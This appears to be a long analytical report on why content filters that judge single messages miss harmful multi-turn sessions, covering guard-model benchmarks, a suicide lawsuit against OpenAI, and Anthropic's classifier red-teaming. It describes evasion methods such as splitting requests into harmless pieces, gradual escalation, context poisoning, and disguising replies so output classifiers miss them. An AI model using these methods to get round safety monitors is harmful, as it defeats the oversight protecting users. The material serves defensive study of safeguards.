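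An override detector would be right to pass all six messages in the supplier session. Microsoft defines a prompt without an attack as a request that fits the system's intended use and contains no attempt to get around its rules, and the thief's messages meet that definition because they use an office assistant for office work. A harm filter has a better chance of catching the thief because fraud is within its scope, but it would need some sign of fraud in the message it was judging.

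### Why filters read so little

Latency is the obvious reason content filters judge one message at a time. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its own filter, a delay few users would notice. In the same test, a guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds and one with 0.6 billion took 37.2, so the software around a model can affect its speed more than its size does. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier with up to 16.6 times lower latency than LLM-based guards and an average F1 on prompts within 1.7 points of the best of them. Checking one message is fast enough to do every time, but rescanning the whole transcript takes longer with each turn.

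Cost grows for the same reason. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* charges by text record, a block of up to 1,000 characters, and LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* uses an example price of $0.38 per 1,000 records. Suppose each user message has 200 characters and each reply 1,800. Checking only the new message takes one record per turn, or six for the supplier session. Checking the transcript up to and including the new message takes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 records, for a total of 36. At these lengths, checking only new messages takes *n* records over *n* turns, while checking the transcript each time takes *n*². Checking the transcript throughout the supplier session would still cost under two cents, so price alone is a weak reason to ignore the history of a short conversation, though it matters more for a service with millions of long ones.

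By the sixth message, this transcript would contain 10,200 characters, slightly over Azure's 10,000-character limit for one call. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the manual for the AISIX gateway, says the gateway splits longer text into chunks and checks each one in a separate call. If it cut the transcript exactly at the limit, message 6 would be alone in the last chunk. The company would pay to scan the full history, but the filter would still judge message 6 without any context.

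Privacy is a better argument against letting a filter store conversations than against letting it read them in full. Google's Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it after the analysis, unless the customer turns on logging. A filter that stored conversations would create another collection of sensitive text to protect. But a stateless filter that receives the full transcript with each check doesn't need to store it.

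Training data may be the hardest limit to remove. The Qwen team used LLMs to generate many of its prompts from examples and keywords for each category. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the votes had an F1 score above 0.9 on a small human-labelled set. This works at scale because a request for instructions to build a weapon usually contains the evidence needed to label it. But an annotator who read all six messages of the supplier session wouldn't know whether the clerk or the thief had typed them.

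### Accuracy on single messages

Harsh and colleagues compared 14 open guard models on 79,331 English texts, one at a time. Six of their results appear below. The false-positive rates follow from the published recall and precision. (For some models, the paper's confusion matrices imply more false alarms, but those matrices don't match its own accuracy figures.)

| Guard model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
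|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, controversial texts blocked | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |

Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3Guard's lead depends heavily on its threshold, since it would have ranked tenth if controversial texts had counted as safe.

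Much of the gap between Llama Guard 4's low recall and Qwen3Guard's higher recall probably reflects what their developers asked them to detect. Meta's categories don't include profanity or ordinary insults, whereas Qwen3Guard's policy lists offensive language, harassment and insults by name. Llama Guard 4's recall was 81 percent for violence and 12 percent for profanity. About 85 percent of the test texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text rated by an automated toxicity scorer. Llama Guard 4 caught 22 percent of the harmful texts in that collection, but 92 percent of those from HarmBench, a set of requests written to test whether models refuse. Harsh and colleagues suggest that the model relies on keywords, but the difference in categories is a simpler explanation.

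Results on other tests vary just as much. In the Qwen team's evaluation, Llama Guard 4's F1 ranged from 51.3 on ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, to 98.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests. *RealGuard* (2026) reports nearly the same spread, from 51.2 to 98.5. The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 89.3 for its own 4-billion-parameter model, but that average uses whichever setting for controversial texts scored better on each benchmark. A company has to choose a setting before it knows which benchmark its traffic resembles. With one setting throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor called PolyGuard.

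More recent figures come mostly from developers testing their own products. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 for two input guards on seven prompt benchmarks. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developer's guards with four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8 percent of harmless items, the lowest rate, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent. Llama Guard 4 again seems to flag text sparingly, but gpt-oss-safeguard had the lowest false-positive rate of the six models in the table above and does not here. It judges text against a written policy, so the testers' choice of policy may account for some of the difference.

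Little of this applies to fraud, because Harsh and colleagues removed financial crime, cybercrime and other non-violent offences from their sources to study a narrower set of harms. Their ranking is therefore little help to a company choosing a filter for its payments team, even if the company only wants to catch requests that mention fraud openly.

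## Why safe messages can make an unsafe session

Even a content filter that scored every message correctly could pass a harmful session, because the harm may lie in how the messages fit together.

### The formal condition

Mishra and colleagues define the failure exactly. They treat a session as a series of turns, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. The label *y* is 1 if the session as a whole breaks a policy and 0 if it doesn't. A function *g* scores each turn alone, and a second function *G* scores each turn together with everything before it. A session has the problem they describe when three statements are true:

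- *y* = 1
- the highest *g*(*t*ᵢ) is below *τ*
- the highest *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) is at least *θ*

Here *τ* is the threshold for single turns and *θ* is the threshold for the score that uses the history. In words, the session is harmful and every turn passes when judged alone, but a score that uses the history would still flag the session.

The filter imagined earlier blocks text at 0.5 and gives message 5 a score of 0.3. Suppose no other message in the supplier session scores higher, and a classifier that scores all six messages together gives the session 0.7, against a threshold of 0.6. If the thief sent the messages, the session meets the condition. If the clerk sent them, the scores are the same but *y* is 0, so the 0.7 is a false alarm.

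The third statement requires only that some suitable *G* exists, so a function that returned 1 for every session would satisfy it. To be useful, the definition must also require *G* to stay below *θ* on most harmless sessions. How well the supplier session fits this stricter definition depends on how often honest clerks send the same six messages.

Whether a session qualifies also depends on the filter. If the company lowered *τ* to 0.25, the filter would block message 5 and the session would no longer qualify, even though the user had behaved the same way. The definition therefore describes a gap between two tools, and a company can measure that gap only for the filter and threshold it uses.

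### Five patterns

Mishra and colleagues describe five ways in which risk can build up:

- **Fragmentation.** The user splits a prohibited task into requests that each look harmless. Researchers also call this a decomposition attack.
- **Behavioural conditioning.** The user keeps reframing a restricted request, and the model moves from refusal towards partial and then fuller help. This is a form of gradual escalation, which means approaching a harmful request by small steps.
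- **Aggregation leakage.** The user collects facts about a person or an asset that are harmless one by one but together allow someone to identify or target it.
- **Intent drift.** The purpose of the session slides from harmless to harmful, as described earlier.
- **Context poisoning.** The user puts misleading text into the conversation, and the model relies on it in later turns as if it were trustworthy.

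The supplier session is mostly aggregation, with some fragmentation, since the thief collects facts and then obtains a draft message that uses them.

These patterns need different remedies. A session that uses fragmentation or aggregation may contain no harmful reply, while conditioning, drift and poisoning usually end in a reply that is harmful by itself. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) makes this point about gradual escalation, which still depends on the model producing a forbidden output that an output filter could block. An escalating session therefore meets the formal condition only if the filter also misses the last reply. That probably happens often, given the low recall of several guard models on single texts. A better single-message filter would help with escalating sessions, but not with sessions in which every reply is acceptable.

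Mishra and colleagues call their list a starting point and have not yet shown that different annotators would sort sessions into the same five groups. Their released test sessions cover fragmentation, conditioning and aggregation, and a larger set adds two other families of attack. Neither set covers drift or poisoning yet. The test is weak evidence that real filters would pass every turn. Its single-turn comparison uses the highest value of the drift measure, but a content filter's score would have been more informative. Its fragmentation sessions also end with a request to combine the pieces, which a good filter might catch.

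### Weak evidence that adds up

Suppose 1 session in 1,000 is misuse, and a user sends eight messages that are each 1.8 times as likely to appear in a misuse session as in a harmless one (for instance, 90 percent versus 50 percent). Suppose also that the messages are independent within each group, so the presence of one doesn't make another more or less likely.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of misuse start at 1 to 999, and each message multiplies them by 1.8. After eight messages, they are

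1.8⁸ / 999 ≈ 110 / 999 ≈ 0.11

which corresponds to a probability of about 10 percent.

| Messages taken into account | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 0.32% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| 6 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 9.9% |

A filter that judges each message alone stays at the second row of the table, giving the eighth message the same 0.18 percent as the first. Any threshold low enough to flag the eighth message would also flag half of all harmless sessions on their first such message. A tool that combines the messages raises its estimate about a hundredfold, to ten percent. That is still too low to justify blocking someone, since nine in ten such sessions would be harmless, but it might justify a closer look. After twelve such messages, misuse would be more likely than not.

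The tool can do this by storing one number per session instead of the text. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each message adds about 0.59 to a running total that starts at about −6.9.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the messages are independent. A clerk covering for a colleague has a single reason to ask about the approver, the calendar and the bank details, so her messages tend to appear together. In the extreme case, the first message would make the other seven certain in both kinds of session, so they would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 0.18 percent. A tool that still multiplied as if the messages were independent would greatly overestimate the risk posed by people who do one ordinary job thoroughly.

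### Evidence that exists only in combination

Adding up evidence fails when no single message carries any. Suppose harmless sessions always ask for exactly one of two things, A or B, each half the time. Misuse sessions ask for both or for neither, each half the time. With the same base rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 2,000 sessions would look like this:

| The session asks for | Harmless sessions | Misuse sessions |
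|---|---|---|
| A only | 999 | 0 |
| B only | 999 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Request A appears in 1,000 of 2,000 sessions, and one of those 1,000 is misuse. The rate of misuse is the same across all 2,000 sessions, so the presence of A is no evidence of whether a session is misuse. The same is true of A's absence, and of the presence or absence of request B. But a tool that checks for A and B together can classify all 2,000 sessions correctly. Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive or (XOR).

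No scoring system that adds up points can separate the misuse sessions from the harmless ones. Suppose every session starts with a score of *c*, request A adds *a* points, and request B adds *b*. The two misuse sessions score *c* + *a* + *b* and *c*, for a total of 2*c* + *a* + *b*. The two harmless sessions score *c* + *a* and *c* + *b*, for the same total. If both misuse scores reached the threshold and both harmless scores fell below it, the misuse total would be larger. The totals are equal, so no choice of points works. Cisco's count of suspicious phrases, described earlier, is a scoring system of this kind.

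Many companies don't let the person who enters a payment also approve it. At such a company, a clerk would ask the assistant how to enter a payment and a manager would ask how to approve one, so an account that asked about both would deserve attention.

The misuse sessions that ask for neither are less realistic, but the example needs them. If misuse sessions always asked for both, each request would be twice as likely in a misuse session as in a harmless one, and a tool could give one point per request and flag any session with two. Adding points fails completely only when the cases balance exactly. Real sessions probably fall between the two examples, so a running total should catch some misuse but miss misuse that depends on particular combinations. Mishra and colleagues trained a small neural network as an alternative to a weighted sum partly because a slight drift in topic may matter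 more when sensitive information is also building up.

### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

The two examples concern what a tool can infer about a user. A related argument concerns what a user can assemble from a model's answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define a filter as a function that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces everything else with a permitted text, such as a refusal. They then describe a forbidden text *w* as

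*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

where the *e*'s are pieces of the text and *S* is the structure that joins them. If every piece is in the permitted set, the filter passes them all, and a user who knows *S* can put *w* together afterwards. Their example is malicious software assembled from ordinary functions, each requested in a separate conversation. They call such requests mosaic prompts, and they credit Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In his version, several robots each perform a step that appears innocent, and the steps together poison a human.

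The argument is sound, but it applies equally to letters, since every forbidden text consists of them and no useful filter can forbid them. Glukhov and colleagues concede that letters would teach nothing to a user who already knew how to arrange them into the forbidden text. The practical danger therefore depends on how much of the necessary knowledge lies in the pieces and how much lies in knowing how to combine them. The thief in the supplier session already knows how payment fraud works, but he doesn't know when this company's approver will be away until the assistant tells him.

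The argument assumes that the user requests each piece in a separate context, so the filter has no access to the other pieces or to the structure. This is true of a request-by-request filter, but not of a classifier that receives the whole supplier session, because all the pieces are in one transcript. The classifier would still have to infer the structure, but nothing in the argument rules that out. If the thief spread his questions over six sessions, the assumption would also hold for any tool limited to one session.

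Glukhov and colleagues also leave out what they call global methods, which combine several sources of information, such as a user's inputs and the model's outputs. They expect mosaic prompts to work against these methods too, but they don't prove it. A global method that included a record of everything an account had asked for would remove the assumption their argument depends on.

The paper's most extreme case is a filter that permits only two different outputs. A user could in theory still recover a forbidden text at one bit per conversation, provided the model follows instructions reliably and no filter blocks the requests themselves. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations. A rate limiter would stop this early, though it is no use against the supplier session. The case shows that an output filter cannot be guaranteed to always work, but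 it implies little about how often one works against real users.

In the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, from computability theory, to argue that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. This limit applies to judging a single output, so a longer history wouldn't remove it. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice. They conclude that developers should rely more on ordinary security measures, including access controls and user monitoring.

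### Measuring what answers give away

The 2024 paper by Glukhov and colleagues replaces the question of whether an output is permitted with a measure of how much a user learns. Let *p*₀ be the user's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and *p*₁ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

*L* = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The first *p*₁ gives a rise more weight when the user ends up confident. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 for the first and only 0.02 for the second.

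To test this, Glukhov and colleagues had a small language model try to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry with help from a larger one. They used only questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and ran the same guard model on every message between the two models. In one condition, the small model split each question into harmless-looking parts, and in the other it used PAIR, an established automated method for getting a model to answer a forbidden question directly.

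| Small model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, split questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, split questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Splitting the questions leaked more information in all four comparisons, though for Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). The flag counts are more relevant to request-by-request filters. An attack typically took six exchanges, but split questions averaged at most 0.34 flags per attack, so at least 66 of every 100 attacks must have raised no flag.

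The experiment is good evidence that a guard model judging single messages can miss a decomposition attack. It is weaker evidence about real danger, because picking the right answer from a list is far easier than carrying out the work the question describes. Some of the gain may have come from the small model working through the question in steps, which could have helped even without the larger model's answers. The comparison also puts PAIR at a disadvantage, because the filter already recognised every test question. The experiment didn't test a classifier that judged all six exchanges together.

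Glukhov and colleagues then ask what a defence would have to guarantee. If one answer leaks at most *ε* on average, they prove that *k* answers leak at most

*kε* + (a term for how the answers depend on each other)

The first term adds up small leaks, as in the example of the eight weak messages. With *ε* at 0.05 and eight questions, it comes to 0.4. The second term covers cases like the XOR example. Suppose a forbidden answer is either yes or no, and a user can obtain two facts that reveal nothing separately but settle the answer together. The user's confidence is 0.5 at the start, still 0.5 after one fact, and 1 after both. Each fact alone leaks 0, but the pair leaks 0.69, all of it in the second term. A limit on each answer therefore limits the total only if the answers are suitably independent, or if the limit already allows for users who know the other fact.

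The proposed defence returns the model's answer with probability *t* and an empty reply otherwise, where *t* is *ε* divided by the largest amount any single answer could leak. If that amount were 0.5 and *ε* were 0.05, *t* would be 0.1, and honest users would get an answer to only one question in ten on every topic where the defence was active.

That defence is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what an honest user can learn under any defence that meets the leakage bound. The limit gets stricter as the user's question overlaps more with the forbidden one. In the supplier session the overlap is complete, because the clerk and the thief both want to know when the approver is away. A defence that hides the date from the thief must therefore hide it from the clerk too.

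These proofs require the provider to list the forbidden questions in advance, know which answers count as harmful, and put bounds on what users already know and how many questions they can ask. They also concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a classifier that catches most misuse without disrupting other users too much. The bound on total leakage applies to a defence that can't use the history, because Glukhov and colleagues assume users can always open a new conversation. A defence with a reliable record of earlier answers could, in principle, answer the first questions freely and become stricter as the total leakage grew. The result therefore supports giving tools a memory, as long as users can't escape it by opening a new conversation.

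### Long conversations without an attacker

A session can also become unsafe when the user isn't trying to defeat any safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

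This resembles behavioural conditioning, except that nobody has to do it on purpose. The weakness is in the model, so an output filter might still catch the eventual reply. But OpenAI reported gaps there too, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The post confirms that OpenAI had observed the problem, but has no figures on how often it occurred or after how many messages.

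OpenAI published the post on the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of which scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent. It alleges that the weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations. Fortune (2025) also reported the total of 377, but took it from the lawsuit and so doesn't independently confirm it.

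If these allegations are accurate, most of the case falls outside the definition by Mishra and colleagues, because many single messages scored well above a common threshold of 50 percent. The filter would have flagged the danger repeatedly, but nothing acted on the accumulated flags. A weekly count would have shown the rise. The complaint also includes an example of the harder problem, in which a turn appears safe but the history makes it dangerous. It alleges that an image Raine uploaded on the day he died scored 0 percent for self-harm risk, despite months of earlier messages that made its meaning clear.

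Edelson PC further alleges that OpenAI could already analyse whole conversations for signs of a crisis. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also had a memory of earlier conversations, but its guidelines were to assume good intentions. If so, the system had the relevant history but no instruction to use it as evidence of risk, which is a limit of training and policy rather than memory.

The complaint also cites test results from OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-5. The plaintiffs interpret these results as showing that GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions and 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The lower score in longer conversations is consistent with OpenAI's post, but the questions in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap.

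OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI also said in the filing that he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from several years before he first used it. LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death* quotes a further defence, reported by NBC, that the case involved "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product.

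Both sides' counts can be true. A safeguard that responds to each message could refer someone to help more than 100 times while the conversations continued and the flags became more frequent. Neither count shows whether ChatGPT caused the death.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family's lawsuit also calls for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm. A single message could trigger such a rule. It might protect some users, but it could also cut off nurses, researchers and worried parents, and it would still miss danger that no single message made explicit.

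### What OpenAI changed

About a week after its August post, OpenAI announced plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls within a month. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* presents both as part of a 120-day programme. Choosing a model based on the state of a conversation is a session-level decision, although a single alarming message could also trigger the switch.

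The Decoder later reported on an update to GPT-5, for which OpenAI claimed more than 95 percent reliability in longer and more challenging conversations. The effect on a user depends on whether that figure applies to single replies or whole conversations. If it applies to single replies, a 5 percent failure rate would still produce an average of one bad reply in every 20 sensitive ones, and a person in distress could easily receive 20 replies in an evening.

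OpenAI published the most direct response to this problem in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes training the model to recognise warning signs that emerge over a conversation, so that it can answer an ordinary-looking request more cautiously if earlier messages change what the request means. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which carry information from one conversation to another. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

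| OpenAI's internal tests | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The figures are improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. A 50 percent relative improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent, which would leave a failure rate of 40 percent, or from 60 to 90 percent, which would leave 10 percent.

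The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note can affect later conversations in which the user never said anything to justify it. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about everyday chats, but it doesn't measure the false-positive rate for the people most likely to trigger a note by mistake, such as someone who writes about suicide for work.

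As of May, the work covered only self-harm and harm to others, so it would not have covered the thief in the supplier session. OpenAI was considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity but didn't mention fraud.

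## Classifiers that read the whole exchange

The safeguard Anthropic published in 2025 judged the user's prompt and the model's reply separately, and attackers found ways to exploit that separation. The 2026 version judges the reply in the context of the prompt.

### Separate verdicts on prompt and reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of rules about which topics to restrict and which to permit. An LLM generates example prompts and replies for each rule, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples. To cover a new danger, developers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

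The input classifier reads the dialogue up to and including the latest prompt. The output classifier reads only the reply and updates its score with every token, so the application can cut off a harmful reply partway through.

In automated tests, a version of Claude with both classifiers blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for Claude's safety training alone. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service. The effect varied a lot by subject. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one general-knowledge exam and 26 percent in a much harder science exam.

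The paper is better known for its red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. None succeeded, but they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point figure comes from a different system.

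In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked a system built to the 2025 design and found two weaknesses. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through harmless text, so the input classifier had nothing obvious to flag until the model put the pieces together. Others had the model disguise its reply so that only someone who had read the prompt could understand it. The output classifier missed these replies partly because it never received the prompt.

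These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly in normal use, but only 32 percent and 49 percent under two attacks that combined scattering with disguise. An attacker may therefore get past the classifiers and still receive a wrong answer. But the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

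### Scoring the reply in context

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which judges the model's output together with the input that produced it. It works as follows:

1. The classifier scores the prompt before the model replies.
2. The model starts generating its reply.
3. After each batch of tokens, the classifier scores the reply so far with the prompt in view.
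4. If a score crosses the threshold, the application stops the reply.

Reading the whole exchange helps with scattered requests because the model often has to reassemble the pieces in its reply, where they are easier to recognise. It also helps with disguised replies, since the user usually explains the disguise in the prompt.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges, so they used it unchanged. It was larger than the old output classifier and also had to read every reply, so the safeguard needed about 50 percent more compute than the 2025 design.

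### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block a response, so developers can set that stage's threshold low.

In their two-stage system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10 percent of traffic. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, screening 100 exchanges takes 100 units for the first stage and 30 for the second, compared with 300 for running the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of the two-stage total, which matches the published share, so the best way to save more is to make the first stage use less compute.

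The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of that reduction came from an updated large classifier with a more efficient setup, which by itself used three times less compute.

A weakness of two-stage screening is that if the small classifier passes a harmful exchange, the large one never receives it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their red-teaming data, but an attack unlike any in that data could still pass.

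### Probes inside the model

The final version uses a probe as its first stage. The numbers that each layer of an LLM calculates for every token are known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations for one token, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. A standard function converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1.

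Probes need little extra computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *AERIC* (2026) reports a smaller but useful saving in waiting time. Short replies to 63 harmful prompts took an average of 1.2 seconds, including generation, with a monitor that read the model's internal states, compared with 2.1 to 3.7 seconds with separate guard models.

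Training a probe to judge a reply in progress is hard because each training label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm for that paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to errors on tokens where the probe is already suspicious. They first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word matters less. The weight for token *t* is then

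*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens)

where *z* is the averaged score. A token with a score of 3 gets about 400 times as much weight as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score to the harmful part when it arrives. A confident false alarm on a harmless exchange also gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because one flag can end the reply.

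Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it, and the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a score of 2 (a probability of 88 percent) and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 (44 percent). The classifier can therefore outweigh a high probe score.

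Google DeepMind uses a similar arrangement with two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to an LLM only if the score falls in between. This combination had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margin of error was wide.

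Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short text became less reliable on long text. One reason is that averaging can hide a short harmful passage. If 10 tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the text looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead gives 5. Several of their new designs therefore use maximums, though a long harmless text then has more chances to produce a misleadingly high score.

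Only someone who runs the model can use a probe. A company that calls Claude or Gemini through a gateway doesn't receive the activations, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or pay for a separate classifier.

### What the red teams found

Cunningham and colleagues invited red teamers to attack four systems, with rewards of up to $35,000. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An LLM compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the answers it produced scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

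| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Classifier cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

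Participants attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They found four methods that got answers to all eight questions from the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one that did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The vulnerability counts are too small to prove much, though the fall in the rate is encouraging. At the rate for the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The four campaigns also differed in their rewards, some of their questions and the model under attack. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

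The reduction in compute is much clearer. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old classifiers' compute, not the model's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to compute when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 percent for the original.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's figure of 87 percent suggests. That figure compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073 percent of queries, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The 0.05 percent comes from a month in which the system scored traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. It is a share of all queries, some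 of which may really have been harmful, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate.

### How much of the session an exchange includes

An exchange may be one prompt and its reply, or include a long conversation before the latest prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe their classifier as judging each part of a reply in its "full conversational context", without giving a limit on the number of earlier turns.

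The 2025 paper supports this broad reading. Its template for the input classifier covers every user and assistant turn up to that point, and the exchange classifier is a repurposed input classifier. The inputs that Sharma and colleagues sampled to estimate costs averaged 19,323 tokens, while the replies averaged 607. Few people type 19,000 tokens at once, so many of those inputs probably included earlier turns or attached documents. A probe also has indirect access to earlier turns, because the model's activations for each new token depend on the text before it.

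Within one session, the system can probably use most of what the model receives. It gets nothing from earlier sessions unless the application adds them to the prompt.

A classifier can read every turn without judging them together. Under the 2025 template, a classifier checks whether "ANY of the turns" contain or request dangerous information. If a company rewrote the rules to cover payment fraud, a classifier with that template would find no turn in the supplier session that asked for help with fraud. Training could partly make up for this, because each label covers a whole exchange and a classifier might learn that certain combinations of turns are dangerous. It would need enough examples of harmless-looking turns that add up to harm.

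The red-teaming results show how well the system catches harmful replies that have been hidden from it, but they provide little evidence of how well it catches sessions in which every reply is acceptable. Participants succeeded only by getting detailed answers to forbidden questions, so every success included at least one reply that the researchers considered harmful.

### Monitors that reread the requests

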